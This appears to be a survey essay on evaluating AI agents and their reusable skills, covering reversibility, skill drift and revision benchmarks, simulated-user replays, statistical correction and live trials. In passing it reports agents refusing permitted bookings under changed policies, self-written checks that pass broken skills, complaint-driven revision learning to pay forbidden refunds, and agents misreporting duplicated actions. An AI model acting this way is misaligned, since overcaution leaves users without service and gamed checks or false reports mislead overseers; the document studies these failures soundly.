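A tester can restore a simulated mailbox after every trial, so deleting a message or emailing the wrong person does no lasting harm. In actual use, the wrong person receives the email. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five levels of reversibility. Whether an action can be undone depends on the tool, whether someone saved the earlier state, and what has changed since. Restoring yesterday's version of a document, for example, would also erase a colleague's edits from this morning.

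Waghmare and Sufi then tested a rule that requires approval before actions that are hard to reverse, applying it to 2,158 recorded runs. It would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and could be traced to a particular action. A simpler rule that only distinguishes reading from writing would have stopped 18. The new rule added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. Because the runs were recordings, the results don't show what an agent would do after a refusal, and it might try to reach the same goal another way.

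### Repeatability and realism

Most of these experiments would have been impossible on live services. Li could not have told a real payment provider to delay a request for 90 seconds, or checked its internal records to see whether it had. Even if he could have, his 25,930 episodes would have sent real charges, posts and emails to real people. Stand-ins also make comparisons fairer, because an agent tested on a live service during an outage would look worse than one tested the day after. They are also cheap to run thousands of times. Live testing can be cheap when it mainly requests data, as in the SilentProbe study, which cost less than $8 in total, but an agent that books real flights would have to pay for them.

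A good stand-in can reproduce any behaviour its programmers understand, including timeouts, rate limits, half-finished batches, out-of-date records, duplicate deliveries and incoming messages. It can also keep a permanent log of actions that would be irreversible in real life. If a stand-in lacks these behaviours, it is because nobody programmed them in.

Only the live service can show how often each failure occurs, which errors the documentation omits, and what has changed since someone built the stand-in. Real websites also try to block automated visitors, for example with CAPTCHAs. *TimeWarp* (2026) gives this as one reason not to run benchmarks on them. A deployed web agent will face the same obstacles. Testers can learn much of this by sending the service harmless requests, as the SilentProbe team did, and then add what they find to the stand-in. But they can't program in a failure nobody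 has seen yet, so only live use can show how an agent copes with one.

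## Skills revised after deployment

Retrying a call helps when a service is briefly down. If the service has changed permanently, someone has to edit the skill that describes it. Suppose a shop's refund skill tells the agent to send the payment provider an amount in dollars, and the provider switches to cents. The agent still sends 40 for a $40 refund, the provider accepts the call, and the customer gets 40 cents.

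Four different things can happen to the shop's skills over time:

- *Skill generation*: a person or a model writes the refund skill for the first time.
- *Skill drift*: the skill stops being valid because the world has changed, as when the provider switches to cents. The text stays the same.
- *Skill revision*: a person or a model edits the text, for example to convert dollars to cents.
- *Learning across tasks*: the agent writes a new skill from experience, such as one for damaged parcels after it has handled several claims. Nothing outside the shop has to change.

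A skill can drift for months before anyone revises it. Revisions can also break skills that had not drifted. SkillGenBench measures only skill generation, so it does not test for either problem.

### Version one and version ten

A one-time score measures the first version of a skill. After nine revisions, users get the tenth version, and its quality depends on how well the system revises the skill.

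An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse a ranking. Two systems each maintain a skill that should handle 20 kinds of request. System A's first version handles 16 of them and system B's handles 14. Every month, an outside change breaks one kind of request that used to work. System A repairs it half the time, but its edits break another kind 20% of the time. System B repairs it 90% of the time and breaks another kind 5% of the time. If W kinds work at the start, r is the chance of a repair and d the chance of damage, the expected number that work after n changes is

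W − n(1 − r + d).

After nine changes, system A's skill handles 16 − 9 × 0.7 = 9.7 kinds on average and system B's handles 14 − 9 × 0.15 = 12.65. System B has been ahead since the fourth change. System A would have scored higher on a test of version one, and adding tasks or improving the verifier would only have increased confidence in choosing it.

### Tasks that must recover and tasks that must keep working

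Comparing these systems properly requires measuring both what revisions repair and what they damage. *Agent Skills Under Change* (Yuan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifecycleSkillBench, which measures both over a series of revisions. Each test starts with a change to the environment and has two sets of tasks. *Affected tasks* fail until the skill is updated, while *protected tasks* have the same requirements as before and should still succeed after the update. The system under test sees the current skill and a notice of the change, but not the tasks used to score it.

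Four checks, each worth 0 or 1, decide whether an update succeeded:

| Factor | Equals 1 if | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| R, recovery | Every affected task passes | Refunds arrive in the right amount |
| K, retention | Every protected task passes | The agent can still exchange an item |
| B, compliance | The agent keeps to every applicable rule | It gets approval for large refunds |
| X, delivery | Every required output exists | The customer's receipt is on file |

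The joint score is their product:

J = R × K × B × X.

The benchmark's overall score is the average of J over all updates. A check that times out or cannot be resolved counts as 0.

The product prevents an agent from scoring well by doing too little. If an airline cuts the limit on passengers per order from five to one but allows separate orders, the updated skill should lead the agent to make three bookings for a family of three. An agent that refuses the family follows the rule, so B is 1, but R is 0, which makes the product 0. Yuan and colleagues often found this pattern when they gave agents changed policies in τ²-bench. The agent attempted no forbidden action in 28 of 44 runs, but it completed the task in only 10 of those 28.

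A system can also reject a proposed update and keep the old skill. This avoids new damage but earns no credit while the affected tasks still fail. The protocol also allows for cases where nothing changes and any edit is unnecessary, where an earlier rule returns, and where a previous version of the skill is restored (*rollback*).

### One error over eight steps

The clearest result comes from four maintenance streams of 16 steps each. Each update in a stream starts from the skill produced by the previous update, so mistakes can persist. Twelve of the 64 steps were rollbacks. In one condition, the model Qwen3.7-Plus rewrote the whole skill at every step, and the skill was in the correct state at 56 of the 64 steps.

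All eight failures came from one field that the model wrote incorrectly at step 8 of one stream. The error stayed in the skill until step 15 and also got into a checkpoint, a version saved for later rollback. A test that checked only the field each update was meant to change would have missed the error. Only one of the 64 rewrites was bad (1.6%), but the skill was faulty for eight of the 64 steps (12.5%) because the error persisted.

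Yuan and colleagues compared this with their own system, CoordinateClosure. It shows the model only the current change, accepts edits to specified parts of the skill, checks the parts that depend on them, and restores old versions directly instead of having the model rewrite them. It reached the correct state at all 64 steps and used 42,225 tokens, compared with 958,833 for rewriting.

The token savings are convincing for large skills with small changes. The accuracy difference is less convincing, because one error in four streams is little evidence of how often rewriting fails. CoordinateClosure also needed help from a program, which used the published rules for the change to repair an edit that had failed the first check. Those rules specified the correct result so fully that a program without any model could reproduce all 64 states, but real notices of change are rarely that complete.

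A more closely matched experiment compared ordinary edits with edits that had to state what kind of requirement they changed, using the same inputs and limits for both. With Qwen3.7-Plus, the edits that stated the kind of requirement passed the first check in 51 of 52 model-written updates, compared with 32 for ordinary edits. With GLM-5.2, the counts were 43 and 37. Part of this gain comes from formatting, since the software could not read 11 of Qwen's ordinary edits and 10 of GLM's. After automatic repair, both kinds of edit reached the correct state every time.

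These figures, none of which is a J score, measure whether the skill's fields had the right values, not whether an agent completed its tasks. In one protected task, an agent with a revised policy changed the database correctly but told the customer the savings were $38.32 when they were $41.64.

The validated part of LifecycleSkillBench is also small. Yuan and colleagues wrote 385 test specifications, 300 of which are variants of 75 scenarios, but they have validated only 19 conditions by running them. Twelve of these come from an existing tool-use benchmark, six are historical changes to time-zone rules and one is an invented retail policy. The researchers used all 19 during development, so there is no separate final test yet. The benchmark currently defines success well and demonstrates how errors persist, but it does not rank systems.

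### Finding the assumption that broke

Yuan and colleagues tell the system what has changed, but a deployed system may have to detect changes itself. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, a monitor that checks for drift before a task fails. SkillGuard treats a skill as a set of *contracts*, assumptions about the outside world that must hold for the skill to work.

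SkillGuard first searches the skill's text for web addresses, version numbers, settings and similar details. A language model then adds assumptions that appear only in prose and classifies each assumption as operational or incidental. For example, a version number is incidental in a comment but operational in an install instruction. SkillGuard checks only the operational assumptions, against either a list of known changes or live sources such as package registries.

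Leaving out the incidental details reduces false alarms. In 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, SkillGuard raised none, while checks that treated every address and version number alike had a false-positive rate of 40%. On known changes, every alarm was correct with all five models Fan and colleagues tried, but the share of changes found ranged from 24% to 76% depending on the model.

They then ran SkillGuard on 49 real skills without telling it what had changed. The researchers had labeled 22 of the skills as drifted in advance. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, including 12 of those 22, so its precision was 86% and its recall 55%. A later review found that the other two flagged skills had also drifted. Precision depends on how common drift is, and nearly half of these skills had drifted. If only 5% of a library had drifted since the last check, about 28% of the alarms would be correct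 at the same error rates. That estimate is too low if the later review was right about the two skills.

A model can also use a broken contract to find where to make the repair. When the model was told only that a skill was out of date, it repaired 10% of skills in one round. It repaired 60% when given a plain description of the change and 78% when given the broken contract, although the difference between these two could be due to chance. A repair counted as successful if the new value appeared in the text and the old one was gone, which did not establish that the skill worked. Repairs that required a new procedure were harder, and SkillGuard fixed none of three skills whose services had changed how users log in.

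### Stale skills that raise no error

The 40-cent refund would leave no error message for a developer to find. In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this *silent staleness*, meaning that an agent can still find and load the skill, but nothing marks its advice as obsolete. They studied skills that explain how to use software libraries, across 105 new releases of 57 libraries. For each release, an agent received the official list of code changes and the skills written for the old version. It had to edit or delete the obsolete lines without changing the valid ones. The median set of skills had 92 obsolete lines.

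Recall is the share of obsolete lines that the agent changed, and precision is the share of its changes that affected obsolete lines. The F1 score combines the two, as in HiL-Bench.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 75.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | 55.7% | 58.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.6% | 74.9% | 29.9% |

The scores are averages over releases, and the other three models had F1 scores between 39.8% and 64.3%. MiniMax-M2.5 left most of the obsolete advice in place. GPT-5.4 removed more of it but changed almost three times as many lines as necessary, giving it more chances to damage valid advice. Telling the models which files were affected raised their average F1 on the 20 hardest releases from 32.8% to 45.0%, so finding the right file was only part of the difficulty.

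These scores measure which lines an agent changed, not whether the replacements were right. Duan and colleagues had model judges read the finished skills, but did not have agents use them on new tasks. They also selected releases that made skills obsolete, so the results do not show how often releases do this in general. The six models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may maintain skills better.

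An agent could avoid stale skills by reading the current source code before every task. In a small test with GPT-5.4 on ten libraries, this worked about as well as using an up-to-date skill, with average scores of 8.64 and 8.68 out of 10. Reading the source used about five times as many tokens, so a skill is worth maintaining mainly if agents will use it often.

### Learning from earlier tasks

An agent can also improve its skills when its environment hasn't changed. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of learning a skill from one example of a task and using it on other examples of the same task. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted all 100 examples across the benchmark's 20 tasks. It succeeded 10.2% of the time without skills and 74.5% with skills written by people.

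The best combination of model and method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the skill in a single pass without revising it, reached 38.8% and closed about 45% of that gap. Averaged over six models, the best method was to write a skill, try it and revise it once. This method reached 31.1%, closing about a third of the gap, and beat the single pass by less than one point.

A new example of the same task is a fairly easy test of learning. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder one. Its 180 tasks are grouped into 30 families, and the tasks in each family share an underlying procedure. The agent works through three tasks in a family and revises its skills using the verifier's feedback. The researchers then freeze the skills and give the agent three harder tasks. One hides the need for the skill inside a broader request, one offers a tempting shortcut, and one requires several skills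 together.

In one condition, ten models each wrote a skill after the first task in a family and revised it when they failed a later one. When the models repeated the tasks they had learned from, seven did better than they had without skills, and the average gain was 4.0 percentage points. On the harder tasks, eight models did worse, one did better and one did the same, for an average loss of 2.6 points. Each model faced only 90 harder tasks, so most of the individual losses could be chance, but the direction was fairly consistent. A developer who retested an agent only on the original tasks would have concluded that its skills were improving.

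Without skills, the ten models solved an average of 34.7% of the harder tasks. With their own revised skills they solved 32.1%, and with condensed records of their earlier attempts they solved 37.6%, so some of the loss seems to come from what agents leave out when they write a skill. Revision did help when agents started from skills that were written with human input and deliberately left incomplete. These skills lowered the average by 2.4 points when used unchanged and raised it by 0.8 points when revised after every attempt.

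*SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured success while agents were still learning. Its 166 tasks are grouped into 20 families of eight or nine, and the tasks within each family follow the same workflow. After each task, the agent learns what the verifier found missing or wrong and can add, edit or delete skills before the next one.

| Model | No skills | Skills revised after each task |
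|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7% | 71.1% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 52.4% | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4% | 55.4% |

GPT 5.3 Codex completed five more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.5 when neither had skills, but 15 fewer when each revised its own skills. The five-task lead is small enough to be chance, but the scores without skills would still have been a poor guide to which model to deploy with skills it revises. Zhao and colleagues found that most models could write a skill, and that the important difference was whether they could recognise and repair a bad one. When a model stored an incorrect skill, it often repeated the mistake in later tasks.

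They also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the full history of its earlier attempts instead of skills, and its success rate fell to 51.0%. This seems to contradict the advantage that Lei and colleagues found for records of past attempts, but those records were condensed, and the useful parts may be harder to find in a full history.

### Revising without a hidden test

In SkillFlow and SkillEvolBench, a verifier checks each attempt against the right answer and reports what went wrong. A deployed agent has no such verifier, so its reasons for revising a skill must come from another source.

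An agent could revise its skills after deployment using its own judgement. Zhong and colleagues tested this over four rounds of revision, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three office tasks. When the model reviewed its own attempts, accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply. When a teacher answered its questions, accuracy kept rising through the fourth round. But the teacher could see the human-written skills, an advantage that few deployed systems have. The benefit also did not appear in the main experiment, which had fewer rounds. There, learning from the teacher averaged 27.5%, below the 30.4% for a single pass.

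A system can also write its own tests. In *OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026), one model session uses documentation and other public sources to write checks, such as whether a dataset has the known number of rows. A separate session revises the skill until it passes the checks or the rounds run out. On SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.6% with the resulting skills, 25.5% without skills and 44.5% with human-written ones, so a method that includes self-written checks can be very effective.

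Passing those checks is still weak evidence that a particular skill works. The researchers compared the checks with the real tests in 84 cases:

| | Real test gave some credit | Real test gave none |
|---|---|---|
| Passed its own checks | 33 | 25 |
| Failed its own checks | 8 | 18 |

Of the 58 cases that passed the checks, 43% scored zero on the real test. On a set of social-reasoning tasks, more revision against the same kind of checks lowered the score, from 82.7% with up to three rounds to 79.9% with up to five and 78.0% with up to ten. The agent scored 81.6% without a skill.

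The danger is greatest when the skill and the check rest on the same mistake. If a model mistakenly treats the payment provider as accepting dollars, it may write a skill that sends dollars and a check that requires them. The skill then passes the check, and the system keeps it. Basing the checks on documentation helps only if the documentation is current. CoEvoSkills, another system, develops skills and their verifier together. Yan and colleagues argue that such signals, which come from the model's own knowledge or from the task itself, can be poorly calibrated.

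User complaints come from outside the system, so they can expose an error that the skill and its checks share. The customer who received 40 cents will probably write in. But people complain about results they dislike, which are not always errors. Suppose 20 customers ask for refunds that the shop's policy forbids, and the agent refuses ten and wrongly pays the other ten. Only the ten it refused have a reason to complain. A system that revises its skill to reduce complaints will learn to pay all 20. Satisfaction is no safer as a signal, since customers' reports of success on τ-bench had little relation to the program's verdicts.

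Logs are useful when a call fails with a clear message, but less so for silent errors such as the 40-cent refund, which the log records as a successful call. The agent's own report may be wrong too, as it usually was when agents duplicated an action in Li's experiments. A system that learns new skills from every run its log marks as successful will save such mistakes as procedures and repeat them.

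Unlike all of these signals, notices of change, such as release notes and package registry updates, don't depend on the agent's opinion of its own work. SkillGuard uses them when they are available. However, they cover only drift and don't show whether a revision worked. To find that out, the operator has to run the new version on affected and protected tasks with known answers before adopting it. Yuan and colleagues tried this on 17 constructed updates to a retail skill, only one of which was valid. The trial runs let that one through and blocked every harmful update. When an update was blocked, the old skill stayed in place with its original fault.

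### The case for frozen skills

Because revision often fails, an operator may prefer to freeze a skill once it works. A reviewer can then read and approve the exact instructions the agent will load, whereas an agent that revises its skills after every task may replace the approved text within hours. If a customer disputes a refund from March, an investigator can find the skill that was in use and run the case again, although the model and the payment service may have changed since. A benchmark score also still applies to the skill that users get.

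A frozen skill can go out of date as the things it depends on change. In Fan and colleagues' live study, 22 of 49 skills were out of date, and freezing them would have preserved their errors. Freezing a skill is safest when little outside it changes, as with a company's own style guide, and riskiest when it depends on services that other companies run.

Operators can keep most of the benefits of freezing skills by numbering each version and approving it before use. CoordinateClosure links every proposed update to the version it would replace, the evidence for it and the software that checked it, so an auditor can trace how the text came about. Duan and colleagues recommend that a skill also state which release of the software it describes, which would let an agent notice a mismatch before following the instructions. Staff have to review every revision, which takes more time the more often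 a company revises its skills.

Numbered versions also make rollback possible, but rollback restores only the skill's text. If the payment provider has switched to cents, restoring the last approved version of the refund skill brings back the 40-cent refunds.

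## Evaluation designs for interactive and changing conditions

An operator who approves a new version of a skill must rely on a test. The tester can check whether the result holds in other conditions by running the same skills on the same tasks with and without a user who answers, with and without service faults, and before and after a change. This is a *crossed design* because it combines every skill with every condition.

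### Reading a crossed test

Suppose two skills for booking business travel have these success rates:

| | Nobody answers | A user answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| Skill B | 54% | 72% | 18 points |

The *main effect* of the user is the average gain, (6 + 18) / 2 = 12 points. The *interaction* is the difference between the two gains, 18 − 6 = 12 points. Skill B trails by 6 points in the static test, so with a user it leads by −6 + 12 = 6 points.

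If both skills had gained 12 points, skill A would score 72% and skill B 66%. The main effect would still be 12 points, but the interaction would be zero and skill A would keep its lead. A tester who knows only that a user raises scores by 12 points on average therefore can't tell whether the static ranking still holds. The ranking reverses when the trailing skill's gain exceeds the leading skill's gain by more than the original lead.

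An interaction takes more runs to measure than a simple difference, because it combines four success rates instead of two, each with its own chance error. With 200 independent runs in each cell of the table, the 95% interval for the 12-point interaction would be about −1 to 25 points. With 400 runs per cell, the interval would be about 3 to 21 points.

Crossing all three factors gives eight conditions. Comparing five skill generators on 100 tasks, with three attempts each, takes 1,500 runs in one condition and 12,000 in all eight. A smaller design tests the static condition and then each factor separately, which takes four conditions and 6,000 runs. This shows whether each factor alone changes the ranking, but not how the factors interact. For example, a payment timeout may do less harm when a customer is there to check whether the money has left the account.

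To keep the comparison fair, the tester should attach a fault to a specific operation, such as the first attempt to charge a card. A fault on "the fifth call" would affect different operations for agents that work in a different order. Stand-ins also have to respond to both the agent and the user. Lu and colleagues gave their simulated students imitation tools for actions such as moving an exam. The tools returned realistic refusals, for example when the exam was less than an hour away. After a change, the tester scores both the old skill and its revision on affected and protected tasks.

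### Replaying real sessions

The user in such a test can be based on recordings of real work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions, with over 229,000 user messages, from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had agreed to log their sessions. In about half of all turns, the user corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted it.

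A developer's messages to one agent often stop making sense when a different agent does the work. Suppose the developer told the first agent to undo a commit (a saved set of code changes) it had made without asking. If the new agent hasn't committed anything, it has nothing to undo, and it may remove good work trying to obey.

A tester can avoid this problem by replaying only one step. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release by cutting off recorded conversations and having the model write the next response. The Decoder reports that the forecasts got the trend right 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. But a single response doesn't show whether the agent would have finished the job after further corrections.

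In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replay whole recorded sessions with a new agent. From 11,260 recordings, they kept 109 with code they could restore, a clear goal and a result they could check without outside services. After each of the agent's turns, a model playing the user reads a summary of the agent's work and either sends a message or stays silent. It follows notes on what the real user asked for, in what order, and what prompted each request. For example, if the real user complained about a missing test, the simulated user should complain only if the new agent also omits that test.

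Seven models attempted each task twice in June 2026. A model judge scored the resulting code against a list of goals fixed in advance, and a score of at least 0.85 counted as a pass. Wu, Zhao and colleagues also measured how much correction each agent needed:

user correction = explicit corrections + 0.2 × nudges,

where a nudge expresses doubt without saying that anything is wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of attempts with a user correction of 1.38 per task, while MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% with 2.17. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.92. Some of that is built in, because the simulated user objects when work is missing or wrong.

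The judge's grading was also strict. Code from the original sessions passed on only 73 of the 93 tasks where it was available. About 35% of the goals that code missed couldn't be shown by code alone, such as explaining a change to the user. Opus 4.8's 63% is therefore closer to what the original sessions achieved than it looks.

A simulated user that must keep to the content and order of the recorded messages is less able to respond to an agent that takes a new path. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) instead uses a recording to model the outcomes the user wanted, called *intents*. Each intent has criteria for judging whether the agent has achieved it, and may have conditions for when the user raises or drops it.

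In one recorded session, a developer asked for a small change to a command-line tool and then had the agent review it. The review suggested adding a hint for users, and the developer asked for one. SWE-WhatIf stores the hint as an intent that stays blocked until a review suggests it. In two replays with the same new agent, the simulated developer asked for the hint only in the one where the agent's review suggested it.

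Kim and colleagues tested whether simulated users notice such differences by replaying 89 sessions with two versions of one agent. A careless version had instructions to repeat actions the real user had objected to, and a careful version had instructions to avoid them. The score for each replay was

share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1),

leaving out the opening request. An agent that needs fewer messages than the original gets a higher score. With a responsive simulated user, the careful version should usually win.

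| Simulated user | Similarity to the real user's replies, three in a row (0–100) | Careful version's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-WhatIf | 44.9 | 66.3% |
| SWE-Together | 40.4 | 55.6% |
| Persona from SWE-INTERACT | 31.4 | 50.6% |
| Goals only, no persona | 24.8 | 55.1% |

Of these four, only SWE-WhatIf had a win rate clearly above the 50% expected by chance. SWE-Together's simulated user often had no suitable message for a new situation. In 96% of its replays, it let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in. SWE-WhatIf's most common error, in 52% of replays, was asking for work the real user never wanted. Kim and colleagues designed both the simulator and the test, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

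They then ranked five models on 58 of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol were almost level overall, at 78.0 and 77.2. On the 35 tasks where no request depended on events during the session, GPT-6 Sol led by 86.3 to 70.6. On the 23 tasks with such requests, Sonnet 5.5 led by 89.2 to 63.2. The gap between the two models therefore shifted by 41.7 points (15.7 + 26.0) between the groups, which the overall scores don't show. But each model attempted each task only once, and the two groups contain different tasks, so the conditional requests may not explain the whole shift. A crossed design would run the same tasks with and without those requests.

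The overall ranking put 9 of the 10 pairs of models in the same order as Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions. SWE-Together's own leaderboard matched Agent Arena on 8, and a difference of one pair is too small to show which replay method predicts real use better.

### Sixteen people replay their own work

Kim and colleagues also invited 16 users of coding agents to supply one of their own sessions. Each person predicted how three named agents would rank, read replays of up to three turns without knowing which agent was which, and then ranked the agents again. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice. Twelve learned that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session. Participants said that 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not.

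The 14 changed rankings are weaker evidence than they seem. Three agents can be ranked in six orders, so if the second rankings had been random, about 13 of the 16 participants would have changed their ranking and about 11 would have changed their first choice. The participants' predictions were therefore a poor guide to their later rankings, but the study doesn't show which were more accurate. The replays may have corrected mistaken expectations, or three turns may have been too few for a stable ranking. Replaying each session several times, or following participants as they worked with the agents, would help to settle this.

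### Correcting simulated runs with a few human ones

Tests with simulated users tend to overstate how well an agent does with people. A tester can measure that error on a small sample and correct for it, using a method called *prediction-powered inference*. It needs a large set of tasks attempted with the simulated user alone, and a small set attempted once with the simulated user and once with a person. The estimated success rate with people is

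S_large + (H_small − S_small),

where S_large is the simulated success rate on the large set, and H_small and S_small are the human and simulated rates on the small set.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 78% of 1,000 runs with simulated users. On another 100 tasks, it succeeds 62% of the time with people and 76% of the time with simulated users. Its estimated success rate with people is 78 + (62 − 76) = 64%.

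Whether this is more precise than the 100 human runs alone depends on how often the person and the simulated user get different outcomes on the same task. If d is the share of tasks where they differ, the variance of the estimate is approximately

S_large(1 − S_large) / 1,000 + [d − (H_small − S_small)²] / 100,

with the rates written as fractions. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of the variance. In the table below, the "weighted correction" column uses a refinement explained next.

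| Tasks with different outcomes | Human runs alone | Full correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 4.9 points | 4.0 points | 3.7 points |
| 30% | 4.9 points | 5.5 points | 4.6 points |

The full correction helps in this example only if the outcomes differ on fewer than about 24% of tasks. Above that, the simulated runs add more noise than information, so the tester would do better to ignore them.

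Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, guard against this by giving the simulated runs a weight w:

H_small + w × (S_large − S_small).

A weight of 1 applies the full correction and gives an estimate of 64%, while a weight of 0 gives the human result of 62%. The best weight here is about 0.7 when 16% of outcomes differ, which gives an estimate of 63.4%, and about 0.3 when 30% differ, which gives 62.7%. With enough data, the weighted estimate is essentially never less precise than the estimate from human runs alone, but with only a few human runs, the weight is uncertain.

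*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule for planning such a study. If simulated runs are plentiful, the share of human runs a tester can avoid is roughly the squared correlation between simulated and human outcomes. In the example, that share is about 45% when the two outcomes differ in 16% of cases, but only 11% when they differ in 30%.

A simulator can match people's overall success rate but be of little use here if it succeeds and fails on different tasks. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which uses 483 conversations with people, therefore measures the gap in overall success rates separately from agreement on individual outcomes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues collected paired data of this kind in their τ-bench conversations.

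An agent's behaviour varies between attempts, so even with a perfect simulator, a single simulated run would often end differently from a run with a person. If every task had a 62% chance of success, two independent attempts would have different outcomes 47% of the time. Averaging several simulated runs per task reduces this noise, but the average can help predict the result with a person only if some tasks are reliably harder than others.

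The correction also assumes that the small set of tasks is a random sample from the same source as the large set. If the tester gives people only the short, easy tasks, the correction will be wrong by an unknown amount. The correction applies only to one agent with one population of users. A new agent may exploit the simulated user's patience more than the old one did, so the tester needs new runs with people before claiming a precise success rate for it.

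### Randomised comparisons in use

Live use shows how agents deal with people who have their own needs rather than people playing a role. Assigning agent versions to users at random makes the comparison between versions fair.

Arena runs a public website where people give agents work such as coding and research. For its Agent Arena evaluation, it assigns the main model at random and compares five outcomes, including whether users mark a task as a success and whether the agent carries out their corrections. People gave Agent Arena 160,480 tasks in one week. Arena also calculates the real cost of each session, which can be higher than a model's listed price suggests if the agent takes more steps or the user needs more turns.

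Arena's method can randomise the tools, instructions and other parts of the agent independently, which would make it a crossed design in live use. So far, the leaderboard covers only the main model. It reports each component's average effect (the main effect), so identifying which model works best with which tools would take a separate analysis. Users can also be mistaken in what they approve, as the surveys on τ-bench suggest.

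Companies run similar comparisons, known as A/B tests, on their own customers. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes tests of recommendation systems in which each round used 10% of live traffic and a control group of the same size. These tests need large samples because the differences between versions are often small. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from about 60% to 62%, a company needs roughly 9,400 independent sessions with each version.

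The user in each of those sessions could be harmed. *GrowthHacker* (2025) points out that a bug in the new version can affect many users before the test is over, and that the company has to build the version to production standard before it learns anything. If the agent sends payments or emails, harm can also reach people outside the test, such as a supplier who bargains with the agent and may not know that a test is under way.

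### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits this harm by giving a new version to a few users first. *SAGE* (2026) describes the stages for a job-search service. Candidate versions must first do well on historical data, where testers can oversample rare searches, such as those in foreign languages. The best candidates then go into an A/B test on live traffic, and the service monitors the winner daily after full release.

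The number of sessions in each stage limits what the operator can conclude from it. If n independent sessions pass without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 such sessions, the rate could still be about 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 sessions without a serious failure, and someone has to check them for failures that raised no error.

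Staged rollouts don't always assign customers at random. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that a mode in which a classifier checks the agent's tool calls would become the default for Pro, Max and Team customers on August 14, 2026. For Enterprise customers it stayed optional at first, so that administrators could review it. This protects organisations with more at stake, but comparing the two groups wouldn't measure the effect of the mode, because they differ in many other ways. An operator could measure the effect by assigning the mode at random within one group.

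### What logs can and cannot show

Logs are the easiest evidence about live use to get, because the sessions have already taken place. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people without exposing individual users' data. In a separate pilot, it let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations.

Logs are good evidence of what people ask for and how often they step in, but much weaker evidence of why one session went better than another. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into the developers' commits. The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote almost all the committed code. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent may have written better code in those sessions or the developer may have checked it less.

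Sessions can also be missing from the logs. A model judge gave the recorded SWE-chat sessions an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 65.9 if 10% of all sessions had ended in failure without being recorded, and 51.2 if 30% had. The developers also chose to publish their sessions, so they are mostly early adopters working on open-source code.

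Replaying recordings also raises a question of consent. In their user study, Kim and colleagues told participants which companies would receive their data, replaced passwords and names on participants' own computers before the upload, and deleted the sessions once the replays were ready. They also warn that a model of how someone writes and gives instructions could be used to imitate that person elsewhere.

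### A field trial and the people who left it

A field trial measures whether an agent helps people with their own work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited 57 experienced software developers and collected data on more than 800 tasks from the developers' own projects. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools. Ten of the developers had taken part in an earlier trial, in which tasks took 19% longer with AI. This time those ten took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

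METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The people and tasks that would probably have gained most from AI were therefore the least likely to be in the data. Random assignment made the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, but it could not correct for tasks that were never submitted.

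A trial that compares two agents should lose fewer participants, since nobody has to work without an agent. It could still lose tasks if developers strongly prefer one agent. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials that assign each developer to one condition for all tasks. The second design would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the condition. However, it would make it harder to recruit people who refuse to work without AI, and it would need more participants for the same precision.

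### Matching claims to evidence

The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support each kind of claim. Every claim also requires checking the verifier or judge against attempts with known outcomes.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | Cost, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Skill A beats skill B with this executor when nobody answers | A static test with fixed execution and enough tasks to rule out chance | – |
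| Skill A also leads when a user answers or a service fails | A crossed test showing that the interaction does not reverse the lead | – |
| A revised skill is better than the old one | Both versions run on affected and protected tasks | – |
| One agent would have served past users better than another | Repeated replays of their sessions, with replies that depend on what the new agent does | SWE-Together: 30,000–74,000 output tokens and 11–39 minutes per task |
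| The agent succeeds with a given share of people | Human runs on a random sample of tasks, alone or combined with simulated runs | Kim and colleagues paid £11 per person for about 70 minutes |
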